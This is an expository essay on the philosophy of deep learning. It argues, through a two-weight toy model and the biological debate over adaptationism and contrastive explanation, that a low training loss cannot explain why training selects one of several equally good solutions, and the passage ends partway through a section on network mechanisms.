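# Why loss reduction does not explain which of many equally good solutions training selects

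## Training, loss and the idea of an adaptationist explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The weights start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless. A training program then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and changes the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer. This measure of how badly the outputs fit the training examples is called the loss.

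Many weight settings can reach the same low loss, and they need not behave alike on anything except the training examples. People usually explain why a trained network has some ability or internal part by saying that having it lowered the loss, but this doesn't explain why training ended at one of these settings rather than another. Biologists have argued for decades over the same kind of explanation, in which a trait exists because of the good it does, and much of the vocabulary for the question about networks comes from them.

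### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Write s for the full list of a network's weights and L for the loss. The gradient of L is another list, with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its entry:

s → s − η∇L

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the training data is slow, so in practice programs use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Because the estimate is noisy, a single step can raise the loss on the full data, but the loss tends to fall over many steps.

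A model with two weights is enough to show the difficulty. It takes two input numbers, x1 and x2, and its output is w1x1 + w2x2. There is one training example, with input (2,1) and target 5. To fit it perfectly the weights must satisfy 2w1 + w2 = 5. Take the squared error as the loss, so that L = (2w1 + w2 − 5)². At the weights (1,1) the output is 3 and the loss is 4. The gradient there is (−8, −4), and with η = 0.05 one step moves the weights to (1.4, 1.2), where the output is 4 and the loss is 1. The next step halves the error again. (With only one example there is nothing to sample, so SGD and ordinary gradient descent coincide here.)

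The equation 2w1 + w2 = 5 describes a whole line of weight settings, and every point on that line has zero loss. Three of them will serve as examples throughout:

| Solution | Weights (w1, w2) | Output on the training input (2,1) | Output on a new input (0,1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (2.5, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| C | (0, 5) | 5 | 5 |

The gradient is zero everywhere on the line, so once the weights are on it they stop moving, whether at A, at B, at C or somewhere else. (Which point gradient descent actually reaches depends on where it starts.)

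Different weight settings can compute the same function. This doesn't happen in the two-weight model, where each setting gives a different function: A computes 2x1 + x2, and B ignores x2. But if a network multiplies its single input by a and then by b, the settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both compute 6x. Large networks have a great deal of this redundancy. For instance, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change any output. So two solutions with the same loss may be the same function written in different weights, or different functions that agree on the training examples.

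### Adaptationism in biology

Biologists explain a trait as an adaptation by naming the benefit for which natural selection favoured it. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives the example of zebra stripes, which some biologists think evolved because they deter biting flies. This effect of stripes can explain why stripes exist as long as it occurred in past generations and helped striped animals leave more offspring.

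The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin thought their colleagues accepted adaptationist explanations far too readily. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), they described an "adaptationist programme" that breaks an organism into separate traits and proposes an adaptive story for each one. If a trait looks worse than it might be, the adaptationist calls it the best available compromise between competing demands, and so attributes the imperfection to adaptation too. They also objected, as Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins summarise in *Adaptationism*, that biologists treated their work as finished once they had an adaptive story that fitted the data reasonably well, and seldom took other kinds of explanation seriously.

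The spandrels of the title are in St Mark's in Venice. A dome that rests on four rounded arches leaves a tapering triangular space between each pair of neighbouring arches, whether or not the architect wants it. The mosaics in these spaces at St Mark's fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had planned the building around them. In biology, a spandrel is a trait that arose as a by-product of selection on something else.

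By-products were only part of the case. Gould and Lewontin listed five alternatives to direct adaptation:

- Chance alone can spread a trait through a population, a process known as genetic drift.
- A trait can change because development or genetics ties it to another trait that selection favours.
- Selection and adaptation can come apart. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread, but if food limits how many young survive, the population ends up no better suited to its surroundings.
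- Related populations can arrive at different and equally good solutions to the same problem, and then the early course of their history settles which solution each one has.
- Organisms can find a use for a structure that was already there for other reasons, as the mosaic-makers did with the spandrels.

A, B and C are a simple example of several equally good solutions. Selection does favor solving the problem, but that doesn't explain why it would favor one of these solutions over another.

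The paper provoked a heated debate. The biologist John Maynard Smith replied that anyone who sets up an optimality model must first define which forms are competing, and that doing so already states developmental constraints. Ernst Mayr went further and argued that the alternatives proposed in the paper all rested on natural selection in the end, which made them legitimate parts of the adaptationist programme. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins judge that neither side won. Selection kept a privileged place in evolutionary explanation, but most biologists no longer treat it as the only explanation.

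Some of the dispute over adaptationism arose because people used the word for different claims. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) separates them. *Empirical* adaptationism is a claim about nature, that selection is so powerful, and the variation it acts on so unconstrained, that one can largely predict evolutionary outcomes from selection alone. *Explanatory* adaptationism is a claim about importance, that the apparent design of organisms is the big question in biology and that selection is the answer to it. *Methodological* adaptationism is a research policy under which biologists start by looking for good design.

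None of the three kinds of adaptationism implies another. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that Richard Dawkins holds the explanatory kind without the empirical one. Kimura's neutral theory attributes most molecular variation to mutation and drift, but this does not trouble Dawkins, because selection could be responsible for every eye and wing even if it accounted for only 1 percent of genetic change. A biologist can also adopt the method without the empirical claim. If constraints are hard to observe directly, it may be useful to calculate the optimum first and then look for what caused any departure from it.

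Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, accepts that the three kinds are logically independent but argues that only the explanatory kind is really adaptationism. The argument depends on the alternatives that a "why" question leaves unstated. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had proposed a test for the empirical kind: selection suffices to explain a trait if adding drift, mutation and constraints to the model would not much improve its predictions. A model that passes this test can explain why the trait evolved rather than another available variant, but not why it evolved rather than a variant that never arose, because the model leaves such variants out. An adaptationist can settle for the first explanation, but opponents of adaptationism can accept it too. Or the adaptationist can insist that the question it answers is the one that matters, which is explanatory adaptationism. Novick also denies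 that the methodological kind is really adaptationism, because a good method for finding adaptations is the best place to start only if adaptations are what biologists most need to find.

This depends on Novick's strict definition, which counts a view as adaptationism only if it excludes the rival views. Someone who just wants to know how well selection predicts outcomes can ignore that definition and keep empirical adaptationism as a matter of degree. The point about unstated alternatives holds either way, and it matters more for networks than which views are called adaptationism.

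### "It is there because it lowers the loss"

The counterpart for training is that a mechanism is there because it lowers the loss. A mechanism here is an identifiable working part of a trained network, such as a single neuron or a group of weights that together carry out a computation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophy paper, comes close to this claim when it describes the function of a weight configuration as "determined by its role in minimizing the loss function during training".

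Godfrey-Smith's distinctions apply fairly well to neural networks. An empirical adaptationist would hold that what a network learns can be predicted from its loss and its data. An explanatory adaptationist would hold that the remarkable fact about networks is how well they perform, and that loss reduction explains it. A methodological adaptationist would advise researchers who find a mechanism to ask first what it contributes to a low loss. Solutions A, B and C pose no problem for the explanatory adaptationist, since all three fit the data and the fit was what needed explaining, but they do for the empirical adaptationist, because the same loss and data are compatible with the answers 1, 0 and 5.

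Adaptationist reasoning comes easily in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that researchers in the field have mostly tried to describe which mechanisms networks contain, and much less often why those mechanisms formed. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, gives an example of how this reasoning can go wrong. Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. When researchers intervened in training to stop such neurons from forming, performance improved, so the presence of these neurons does not show that the network needs them.

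That result covers one kind of neuron in one kind of network, so it doesn't show how often the inference fails. The selective neurons may never have helped, or they may have lowered the loss early in training and later become unnecessary. In the second case, they are there because they lowered the loss, even though the network no longer needs them. Saphra's earlier essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, allows for both possibilities. It compares some features of trained networks to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function, and others to junk DNA, and it recommends checking several stages of training before choosing an explanation.

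### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

The same essay concedes that SGD "is not literally biological evolution", but mathematically the two are close. A standard equation in quantitative genetics, due to Russell Lande, gives the change in a population's average trait as G∇ln W̄, where W̄ is mean fitness and G measures the heritable variation in the population. This is gradient ascent on the logarithm of mean fitness. If the negative of the loss replaces log fitness, the formula becomes gradient descent on the loss, with G in place of the learning rate.

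Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, makes the connection exact for asexual populations by showing that SGD with the right noise added is a faithful simulation of Darwinian evolution. The added noise represents genetic drift, and its form has to follow from the mutation rate and from how the population's variance changes between generations. The noise in ordinary SGD comes from the random choice of training examples and has a different structure, so Grimmer has not shown that an ordinary training run simulates evolution.

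Lande's equation also describes the average of a population, whereas a training run has only one network. The program overwrites the network's old weights with new ones, and nothing dies or leaves offspring. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, but the gradient steers each change of the weights towards a lower loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls this the crucial disanalogy and then sets it aside, because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That may be good enough for deciding whether a network's states have functions. It is less satisfactory for explaining why training produced one solution and not another, because in natural selection the successful variant usually competed with rivals that actually existed.

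Some writers look for the missing population inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as an abundant stock of variation, in which gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. Garson's theory of function gives this idea some support. On his theory, a trait can have a function if it did something that caused it to be kept while alternatives were lost, even if it did not help its bearer to reproduce. The main example is the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. The brain keeps some synapses and loses others, although synapses do not have offspring.

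But Garson does require that the retention happen within a population. The parts of a single network might count as a population, since training strengthens some and weakens others. Whole solutions cannot, because if a run ends at A, B and C never existed in that run for A to outlast. A's weights may well have the function of fitting the training example, but they did not acquire it in competition with B.

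Another option is to appeal to learning instead of selection. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) finds it unclear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, but notes that learning is sufficient on some prominent theories. The philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory is one of these. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on Shea's list of processes that can fix what counts as success for a system, which includes learning from feedback, natural selection and contribution to the system's own persistence. The paper looks for such a process in the training of language models.

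*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives the most liberal account of selection, which requires neither a population nor reproduction. It sets three conditions: the features of a system must vary randomly, some states must last longer than others, and each state's persistence must be similar to that of the states just before it. Arthur illustrates the process with a combination lock of 23 letter wheels, an example adapted from Dawkins. At one random guess per second, getting every letter of a given phrase right at once would take about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the correct letter, the search takes about ten minutes, using a single lock rather than a population of them.

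Arthur applies the conditions to SGD, though mostly, in his words, "to stimulate ideas". The updates supply the variation. States near the optimum last longer because their gradients are smaller, and a small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before. An obvious objection is that the gradient biases the variation. Arthur replies that admitting biased search does little harm, since animal breeders also control the variation among offspring. This stretches the word "randomly" considerably, especially in the two-weight model, where there is only one training example and the updates contain no randomness.

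If one grants the point anyway, the condition about persistence still rules out selection among solutions on the zero-loss line. Arthur excludes genetic drift from cumulative selection by definition, because neutral variants do not differ in their tendency to persist. The solutions on the line are neutral in the same way. The gradient is zero at A, B and C, so each would last as long as the others. Even on this generous definition, selection for low loss can bring the weights to the line but does not favour any point on it.

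## What a low loss explains and what it leaves unexplained

Suppose training ends at A in the two-weight model, and someone explains this by saying that A has zero loss. B and C also have zero loss, so the same explanation would apply if training had ended at either of them. Whether this is a fault depends on what the questioner wanted to know. Philosophers of science study this issue as contrastive explanation, which means explaining why one thing happened rather than another.

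### Why this rather than that

Alan Garfinkel illustrated the idea with the bank robber Willie Sutton. As Sober retells it in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, someone who asks why Willie robbed banks may want to know why he robbed them rather than candy stores, why he robbed them rather than painting them pink, or why Willie rather than Sue robbed them. An answer to one of these questions usually doesn't answer the others. Philosophers call the alternative that did not happen the foil. Bas van Fraassen held that every why-question involves foils, because to ask why P is to ask why P in contrast to the other members of some set of alternatives (quoted in Shan, *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*).

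Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. To explain why the event happened rather than some alternative, we mention a part of that history that would have been missing if the alternative had happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University in Melbourne had invited him. He also likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. That liking helped cause the trip, but it would also have helped cause a trip to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne. A's zero loss seems similar, because the equally good solutions that training didn't select have zero loss too.

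In *Making a Difference*, Lipton objects that Lewis's condition is too easy to meet. Smith has contracted paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones has not. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis cannot explain why he rather than Jones has paresis. Yet it meets Lewis's condition, because it caused Smith's paresis and would not have caused Jones's. The same problem arises with the trip to Melbourne if Oxford had also sent an invitation. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference between the two cases, meaning a cause of what happened and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the foil case, such as Jones not having had syphilis.

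This difference condition suits comparisons between training runs. If one run ends at A and another at B, and both reached zero loss, then zero loss can't explain why they ended differently, just as a disease that both patients had can't explain why their outcomes differed. Lipton adds that a question about Smith and Jones is often a substitute for a question about Smith alone. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself in a nearby possible world where he stayed healthy. Nobody can do that with a patient, but researchers can come close with a network by repeating a run with the same seed (the number that fixes its random choices) and changing one thing.

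Some contrasts do not involve two separate histories at all. If a coin with a heavy bias towards heads lands heads, the bias explains both why it landed heads and why it did not land tails. Sober therefore proposes a condition that covers Lipton's cases and this one. Let E be what happened and F the foil. Then X gives a causal explanation of why E happened rather than F if and only if:

- X is true, E happened and F did not.
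- X adequately describes events or processes that caused E and also caused F not to happen.
- X gives E a higher probability than F.

The most important requirement is that a cause make the actual outcome more probable than the alternative. A coin's fairness doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails, and neither does a bias towards tails. Only a minority of people with late-stage syphilis develop paresis. So if Smith had syphilis and Jones didn't, syphilis can explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, but not why Smith has paresis rather than not having it.

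### The argument in four steps

With this condition in hand, the argument about loss is short:

1. The question is why training ended at A rather than B.
2. An answer must favour A over B.
3. The loss reached is the same at A and at B.
4. So the loss reached is not an answer.

The loss does explain why training ended at A rather than at a bad fit such as (1, 1), where the loss is 4. Gradient descent keeps moving the weights as long as the loss has a slope, and it has one at (1, 1). In a similar example from Sober, someone draws a green ball at random from an urn in which 20 percent of the balls are green and the rest are red. The contents of the urn explain why the ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red. In the same way, knowing that training drove the loss to zero rules out (1, 1) but leaves both A and B possible.

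Strictly speaking, a final loss of zero cannot cause the weights to be at A, because the weights determine the loss. On Lewis's charitable reading, someone who says we have lungs because they keep us alive means that lungs came from whatever process tends to produce life-sustaining organs. Similarly, someone who explains a mechanism by its low loss means that it came from a process that lowers the loss. This tells us something about the mechanism's history, but it would have been equally true of B.

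### Does an explanation need a foil?

Wesley Salmon denied that all explanations are contrastive. He thought an urn's contents could explain why a green ball was drawn, even if they gave that outcome a probability of only 0.2 and did not explain why the ball was green rather than red. Carl Hempel had earlier required an explanation to give its outcome a probability above one half, but Salmon and Richard Jeffrey had good counterexamples. If two parents each carry one copy of a gene variant, this explains why their child has two copies, even though the chance of that was one in four.

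The dispute continues, and Shan judges that neither side has made its case. Contrastivists argue that a question such as "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" has no definite answer until someone adds a foil, since it could mean why it burned green rather than yellow, or why it burned rather than not burning. Paul Markwick replied that a person might want to know where the green colour came from without thinking of other colours. Gijsbers concludes that no substantial disagreement remains once the relation between the two kinds of explanation is clear, because any explanation people actually give covers only some of the possible contrasts.

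The argument about loss depends little on who is right, because Premise 1 is about a specific question that includes a foil. Someone who prefers to ask only "Why A?" may accept the low loss as part of the answer, but must then accept the same answer for B and C. That answer does not explain why the network outputs 1 rather than 5 on the new input (0, 1).

An explanation of why the weights are at A does not always explain why they are at A rather than B, even though they cannot be at both. Lipton shows this with a race that only one runner can win. If Johnson runs especially well at high altitude and Christie does not, the altitude of the track may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist.

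One could also weaken premise 2. Christopher Hitchcock does not require an answer to favour what happened. On his account, as Sober reports it, a fact bears on the question "Why E rather than F?" if it changes the probability of E, given that one of the two happened. Sober thinks this asks too little, but the loss reached fails even here. Every run that ends at A or B has zero loss, so:

Pr(A | zero loss, and A or B) = Pr(A | A or B)

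If we already know that the run ended at A or B, we learn nothing more from the fact that the loss was zero. The conclusion therefore holds under Lewis's, Lipton's and Hitchcock's versions of the condition as well as Sober's.

### Losses that are nearly equal

Premise 3 may look like an artefact of the toy model, because two real networks hardly ever have exactly the same loss. We can make the losses differ slightly by giving the two-weight model a second training example, with input (0.01, −0.02) and target 0, and using the sum of the two squared errors as the loss. A fits the new example perfectly, but C outputs −0.1. C's loss is now 0.01, and the loss slopes down very gently from C to A along the old zero-loss line.

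At a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent still halves the error on the original example at every step, but it takes about 14,000 steps to cover half the distance from C to A. A run that arrives near C and stops after 100 steps has covered about half a percent of that distance. After 100,000 steps, it is very close to A. A's lower loss explains where the long run ended, because the difference in loss had time to move the weights, but it doesn't explain where the short run stopped, although A had the lower loss then too.

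In other cases, training would not reach the better solution however long it ran. The gradient depends only on the loss very near the current weights. If a ridge of higher loss lies between two solutions, ordinary gradient descent with small steps can settle at the slightly worse one and stay there. So a difference in final loss explains which solution training selects only when that difference could have affected training.

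This objection limits the argument to solutions whose losses are equal or differ by too little to have affected training. How common such cases are is an empirical question, though networks with nearly the same loss can behave differently on new inputs. Where a difference in loss did drive the weights from one solution to another, "it lowered the loss" is a good explanation of why training selected the second.

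### The level of the loss and its slope

A defender of the loss has a better reply available, which is that the argument attacks the wrong thing. "Loss reduction" may refer to the level that training reaches at the end, but it may also refer to the slope that training follows along the way. A and B are at the same level. The slope, together with the starting point, fixes the whole path of gradient descent, and so it fixes whether the path ends at A or B. (For SGD one has to add the order in which the program draws the training examples.)

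This is correct, and the two-weight model shows how much it achieves. Here are three runs on the original training example, again with a learning rate of 0.05:

| Run | Start | After one step | After two steps | Approaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To A | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.75) | (2, 1) |
| To B | (0.5, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −0.25) | (2.5, 0) |
| To C | (−2, 4) | (−1, 4.5) | (−0.5, 4.75) | (0, 5) |
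| Loss in all three runs | 25 | 6.25 | 1.5625 | 0 |

For the run to A, the starting point and the slope together give A a probability of 1 and B a probability of 0. They also describe the process that brought the weights to A and kept them away from B, so they fully meet Sober's condition. The objection is therefore right that the loss function is part of the explanation, and it would be a mistake to conclude from the four steps that the loss has nothing to do with which solution training reaches.

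But this reply no longer explains A's presence by the good A does, which is what made the explanation adaptationist. The slope that moved the first run away from (0, 0) is a property of the bad weight settings the run passed through, and it doesn't make A a better fit than B.

The three runs also have the same loss after every step, so their loss curves are identical. Their gradients are the same too, so each run's first step adds (1, 0.5) to the weights, its second adds (0.5, 0.25), and so on. By Lipton's condition, then, the difference in starting points explains why one run ended at A and another at B, since the gradients were the same in both. The gradients match exactly because in this model they depend only on the error. In larger networks, runs with different starting points usually have different gradients as well.

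The slope and the starting point also don't quite determine which solution training reaches, because the program needs a rule for turning a slope into a step. Ordinary gradient descent moves w1 twice as far as w2 in this model. A rule that used only the signs of the gradient's entries and moved both weights equally would take a run from (0, 0) towards (5/3, 5/3), which also has zero loss.

An explanation that records the exact starting point has its own drawback. Sober imagines 1,000 draws from the urn, with replacement, that give 205 green balls and 795 red ones. The urn's contents explain why each of the 795 was red rather than green, but not why each of the 205 was green rather than red. A deterministic theory would explain the color of every ball drawn, though it might need a thousand separate physical stories to do so. Sober counts both detail and unification as virtues of explanations,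 and here they conflict.

A complete record of a training run's starting weights and random choices explains that run's outcome, but each run needs its own record. Suppose researchers know only that a certain kind of training ends near one of two equally good solutions, A four times out of five and B otherwise. The cause of that tendency might explain why a typical run ends near A, but not why an exceptional run ended near B. An equilibrium explanation, which shows that a wide range of starting points leads to the same solution, would supply some of the generality that the complete record lacks.

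### Selection of and selection for

Biologists have a related problem with traits that always occur together. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) imagines a population in which some organisms have hearts and the others have none. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, so the same organisms do both, and they leave more offspring. Sober describes this as selection *of* both traits, because the organisms that have them are on average fitter than the others. Selection *for* a trait also requires that the trait cause organisms to survive and reproduce better, so there was selection for pumping blood but not for thumping.

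Sober illustrates the distinction with a toy containing balls of three sizes. All the largest balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the smallest green. When someone shakes the toy, the balls fall through discs with smaller and smaller holes, and only the green ones reach the bottom. The toy selects the green balls for their small size rather than their color.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that evolutionary theory has no right to this distinction. Frogs snap at flies. If nearly all the small black dots in a frog's surroundings are flies, a frog that snaps at black dots will catch just as many. Fodor asks what could make it true that frogs were selected for snapping at flies and not for snapping at dots. The difference has to lie in what would have happened if, say, most of the dots had been pellets. Fodor thinks only an agent with one of the traits in mind,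 or general laws about which traits win against which, could settle that. Natural selection has no mind, and he thinks there are no such laws, because nearly every trait, such as being small, helps some creatures and harms others.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replies that Fodor overlooked the simple point that "selection for" is a causal notion. If the heart's pumping caused organisms to survive and its thumping did not, then there was selection for pumping, and no agent has to intend it. He also thinks there are laws of selection once one specifies the environment. In a simplified version of R. A. Fisher's sex-ratio model, for example, a population mates at random, and sons and daughters take the same resources to rear. Selection will then favour parents who produce equal numbers of each over parents who produce more daughters. Biologists can also separate the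 traits by experiment. They can ask how an organism would fare if its heart thumped without pumping, or pumped silently, and they can disable one of two linked genes while leaving the other intact.

Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, in their replies to reviewers of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), said they had never denied that one trait causes fitness and the other does not, or that scientists can find out which. They argued that the theory of natural selection does not account for the difference. Scientists can run experiments, but selection responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and two traits that always occur together have the same correlation with fitness. They added that if "selected for" just means "caused reproductive success", reproductive success cannot explain why a trait was selected for, any more than being a bachelor explains being unmarried.

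The point about definitions has some merit, but it does little to weaken Sober's argument. A biologist who explains why organisms have hearts by saying that hearts pump blood is claiming that pumping kept organisms alive, which could have turned out to be false. Selection can also act on a trait without any process that identifies it as the cause, just as the toy sorts by size rather than colour without any mechanism for identifying which one matters. For traits like pumping and thumping, Sober's argument is the stronger one.

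### Two rules that agree on all the training data

Fodor thought learning had the same problem as evolution, since two mental states with different content can lead to the same behaviour and the same rewards. Neural networks provide clear examples. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, a rule that detects cows and a rule that detects grass fit the photographs equally well.

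The two-weight model shows the problem. Suppose x1 is twice x2 in every training example, as in (2, 1) with target 5 and (4, 2) with target 10. B computes 2.5x1 and ignores x2, while C computes 5x2 and ignores x1. Both are right on every example, and adding more examples of the same kind will never distinguish between them.

Sober's reply to Fodor settles part of this. In a network at B, the output changes when x1 changes and x2 is held fixed, but not when x2 alone changes. So there is a fact about which input the network uses, and an experiment can establish it. This network also achieved its low loss by using x1.

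The comparison with hearts fails here because thumping never kept anything alive, whereas using x2 would have lowered the loss exactly as much as using x1. The experiment shows which rule the network has, but it can't show that this rule had an advantage in loss over the other, because there was none. In Sober's terms, there can be selection for using x1 in the network at B and for using x2 in the network at C, but this doesn't explain why training produced one network rather than the other.

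Gradient descent responds to the scale of the inputs as well as to their correlation with the target, so Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's claim that selection responds only to correlations does not carry over to it either. Both inputs correlate perfectly with the target, yet every step in the three runs above moved w1 twice as far as w2, because each entry of the gradient is proportional to the corresponding input and x1 is twice as large as x2. A run on the example (2, 1) that begins at (0, 0) therefore ends at A, where x1 contributes 4 to the output of 5 and x2 contributes 1. Measuring x2 in units a third of the size would make the input (2, 3), and a run from the same starting weights would end with x1 contributing about 1.5 and x2 about 3.5.

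## How solutions can be equally good and still differ

B and C fit the same training example, but a single new input is enough to tell them apart. Other solutions with equal loss give the same output on every possible input and differ only inside the network. What needs explaining depends on the kind of difference:

| What the solutions share | What differs | Example | What needs explaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
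| Output on every input | Only the weights | Two neurons swap places | Why the run ended with these weights |
| Output on every input | The internal mechanism | One network draws both halves of a face with the same weights, another uses separate weights for each half | Why the network computes its function this way |
| Output on the training examples | Output on new inputs | A and B | Why the network follows this rule rather than another |

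Solutions that differ in mechanism also differ in weights, so the distinction between the top two rows depends on what counts as a mechanism.

### Different weights, same function

The neurons in a layer of 20 can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 equivalent ways. Programs normally draw the starting weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution, which makes each ordering equally likely. The random draw alone then explains which ordering a run ends with.

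Rescaling is less trivial. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying the weights into such a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number does not change the network's output. The weights a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both compute 6x for the same reason.

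Suppose training continues on a new example with input 1 and target 7. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient descent moves the weights (2, 3) to (2.06, 3.04) and the weights (1, 6) to (1.12, 6.02). The networks now compute about 6.26x and 6.74x, although no test of their outputs could have distinguished them before this step.

### Different mechanisms, same function

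Two networks can also compute the same outputs in different ways. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared such networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its color. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures, and the program mutated and crossed their networks to make the next generation. The site set no target. Over many generations, visitors bred thousands of pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

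Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to a regular layered form, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. They trained it for 100,000 steps, using all 256 × 256 pixels at every step. The resulting image looks the same as the original. Because the image shows the network's output at every pixel, there are hardly any new inputs on which the two networks could differ.

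They then plotted each neuron's activity across all the pixels. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the copy, the neurons show an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the final output, and changing any single weight just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organization unified and factored, and the copy's fractured and entangled.

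Looking at neurons one at a time could be misleading, since a network might spread a tidy mechanism over combinations of neurons. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) checked this by replotting each layer along its main directions of variation, but the copy looked only slightly tidier. Changing the copy's weights along random directions still distorted its image, while changing the original's produced recognizable variations on a skull. The copies aren't perfect, and the paper calls the butterfly "nearly identical", but such a small error can hardly explain so large an internal difference.

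This is good evidence that the error on the picture doesn't determine the mechanism, but weaker evidence about what does. The evolved networks came from a process with human selection, random mutation and an architecture that grew over time, and any of these might be responsible. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the people choosing the pictures with an AI model that processes images and text. The skull network it examined was less fractured than the gradient-descent copy, but had no separate controls for the mouth or eyes. A single network is weak evidence about which part of the process matters.

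How the two networks draw their skulls matters even if the skulls look the same. One reason is that the networks respond differently to further training, as Lehman and Stanley (2026) found in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their simplest experiment uses the function |x|, whose graph is a V. They hand-built a network that adds the outputs of two ReLUs, one receiving x and the other −x, so that a single later weight controls the slope of both arms. Other networks with the same architecture learned |x| from examples by SGD.

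Next they trained all these networks on positive inputs only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again 20 times, and tested whether the networks still gave the right outputs on negative inputs. The hand-built networks got slightly worse over the 20 rounds, and the SGD networks got worse much faster. But the hand-built networks had this advantage only when the slope changed in small steps and the new target was also a V. They lost it when the new target was a sawtooth wave. Similarly, the Picbreeder networks withstood changes such as an opening mouth better than their copies did, but forgot badly when the new target was a skull with an X painted on one side.

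A mechanism can make some later changes easier to learn, but this advantage doesn't lower the loss during the original training, so it can't explain why a network acquired the mechanism. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, draws a parallel with evolvability in biology. Just as some genotypes evolve more readily than others that produce the same organism, some networks are easier to understand than others with the same behavior.

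### How much freedom a function leaves

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much the inside of a network can vary when its function is fixed, at least for two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the activity of its hidden neurons, and multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. Let Q be any invertible matrix of the right size. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes nothing in the output, because

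(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

This is the redundancy of a and b again, with matrices in place of numbers. The hidden activity changes from W₁x to QW₁x. Researchers often compare networks by which inputs produce similar hidden activity, and most choices of Q change which inputs those are.

Braun and colleagues showed how far this freedom goes using a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that made the hidden activity form the shape of an elephant while the outputs stayed correct. They also altered a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits so that its hidden activity for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its classifications of the training images.

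Ordinary training did not produce these elephants. Trained from small weights, the digit network developed hidden activity organized by digit, and the researchers needed a separate optimization procedure to move the network away from that solution. The elephants therefore show that such solutions exist, but not how often training would reach one. They also make the result of ordinary training more puzzling, because training reached an orderly solution even though disorderly ones classify the training images equally well.

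In the linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights requires an orderly solution, while low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. The network with weights a and b shows why. If small independent errors with variance σ² disturb both weights, the expected squared error on the input 1 is about σ²(a² + b²), which is 13σ² for the weights (2, 3) and 37σ² for (1, 6). In the larger networks, the most robust solutions are the ones that keep both the hidden activity and the output weights small, and for these the training data alone determine which inputs produce similar hidden activity.

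An adaptationist could cite this benefit, but it does not lower the training loss. The loss measures how well the network does with exactly the weights it has, and it is the same for (2, 3) and (1, 6). If training does favor robust solutions, the reason must be in another part of the training procedure.

### One network, many descriptions

Comparing mechanisms is harder if a network's mechanism can be described in more than one way. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

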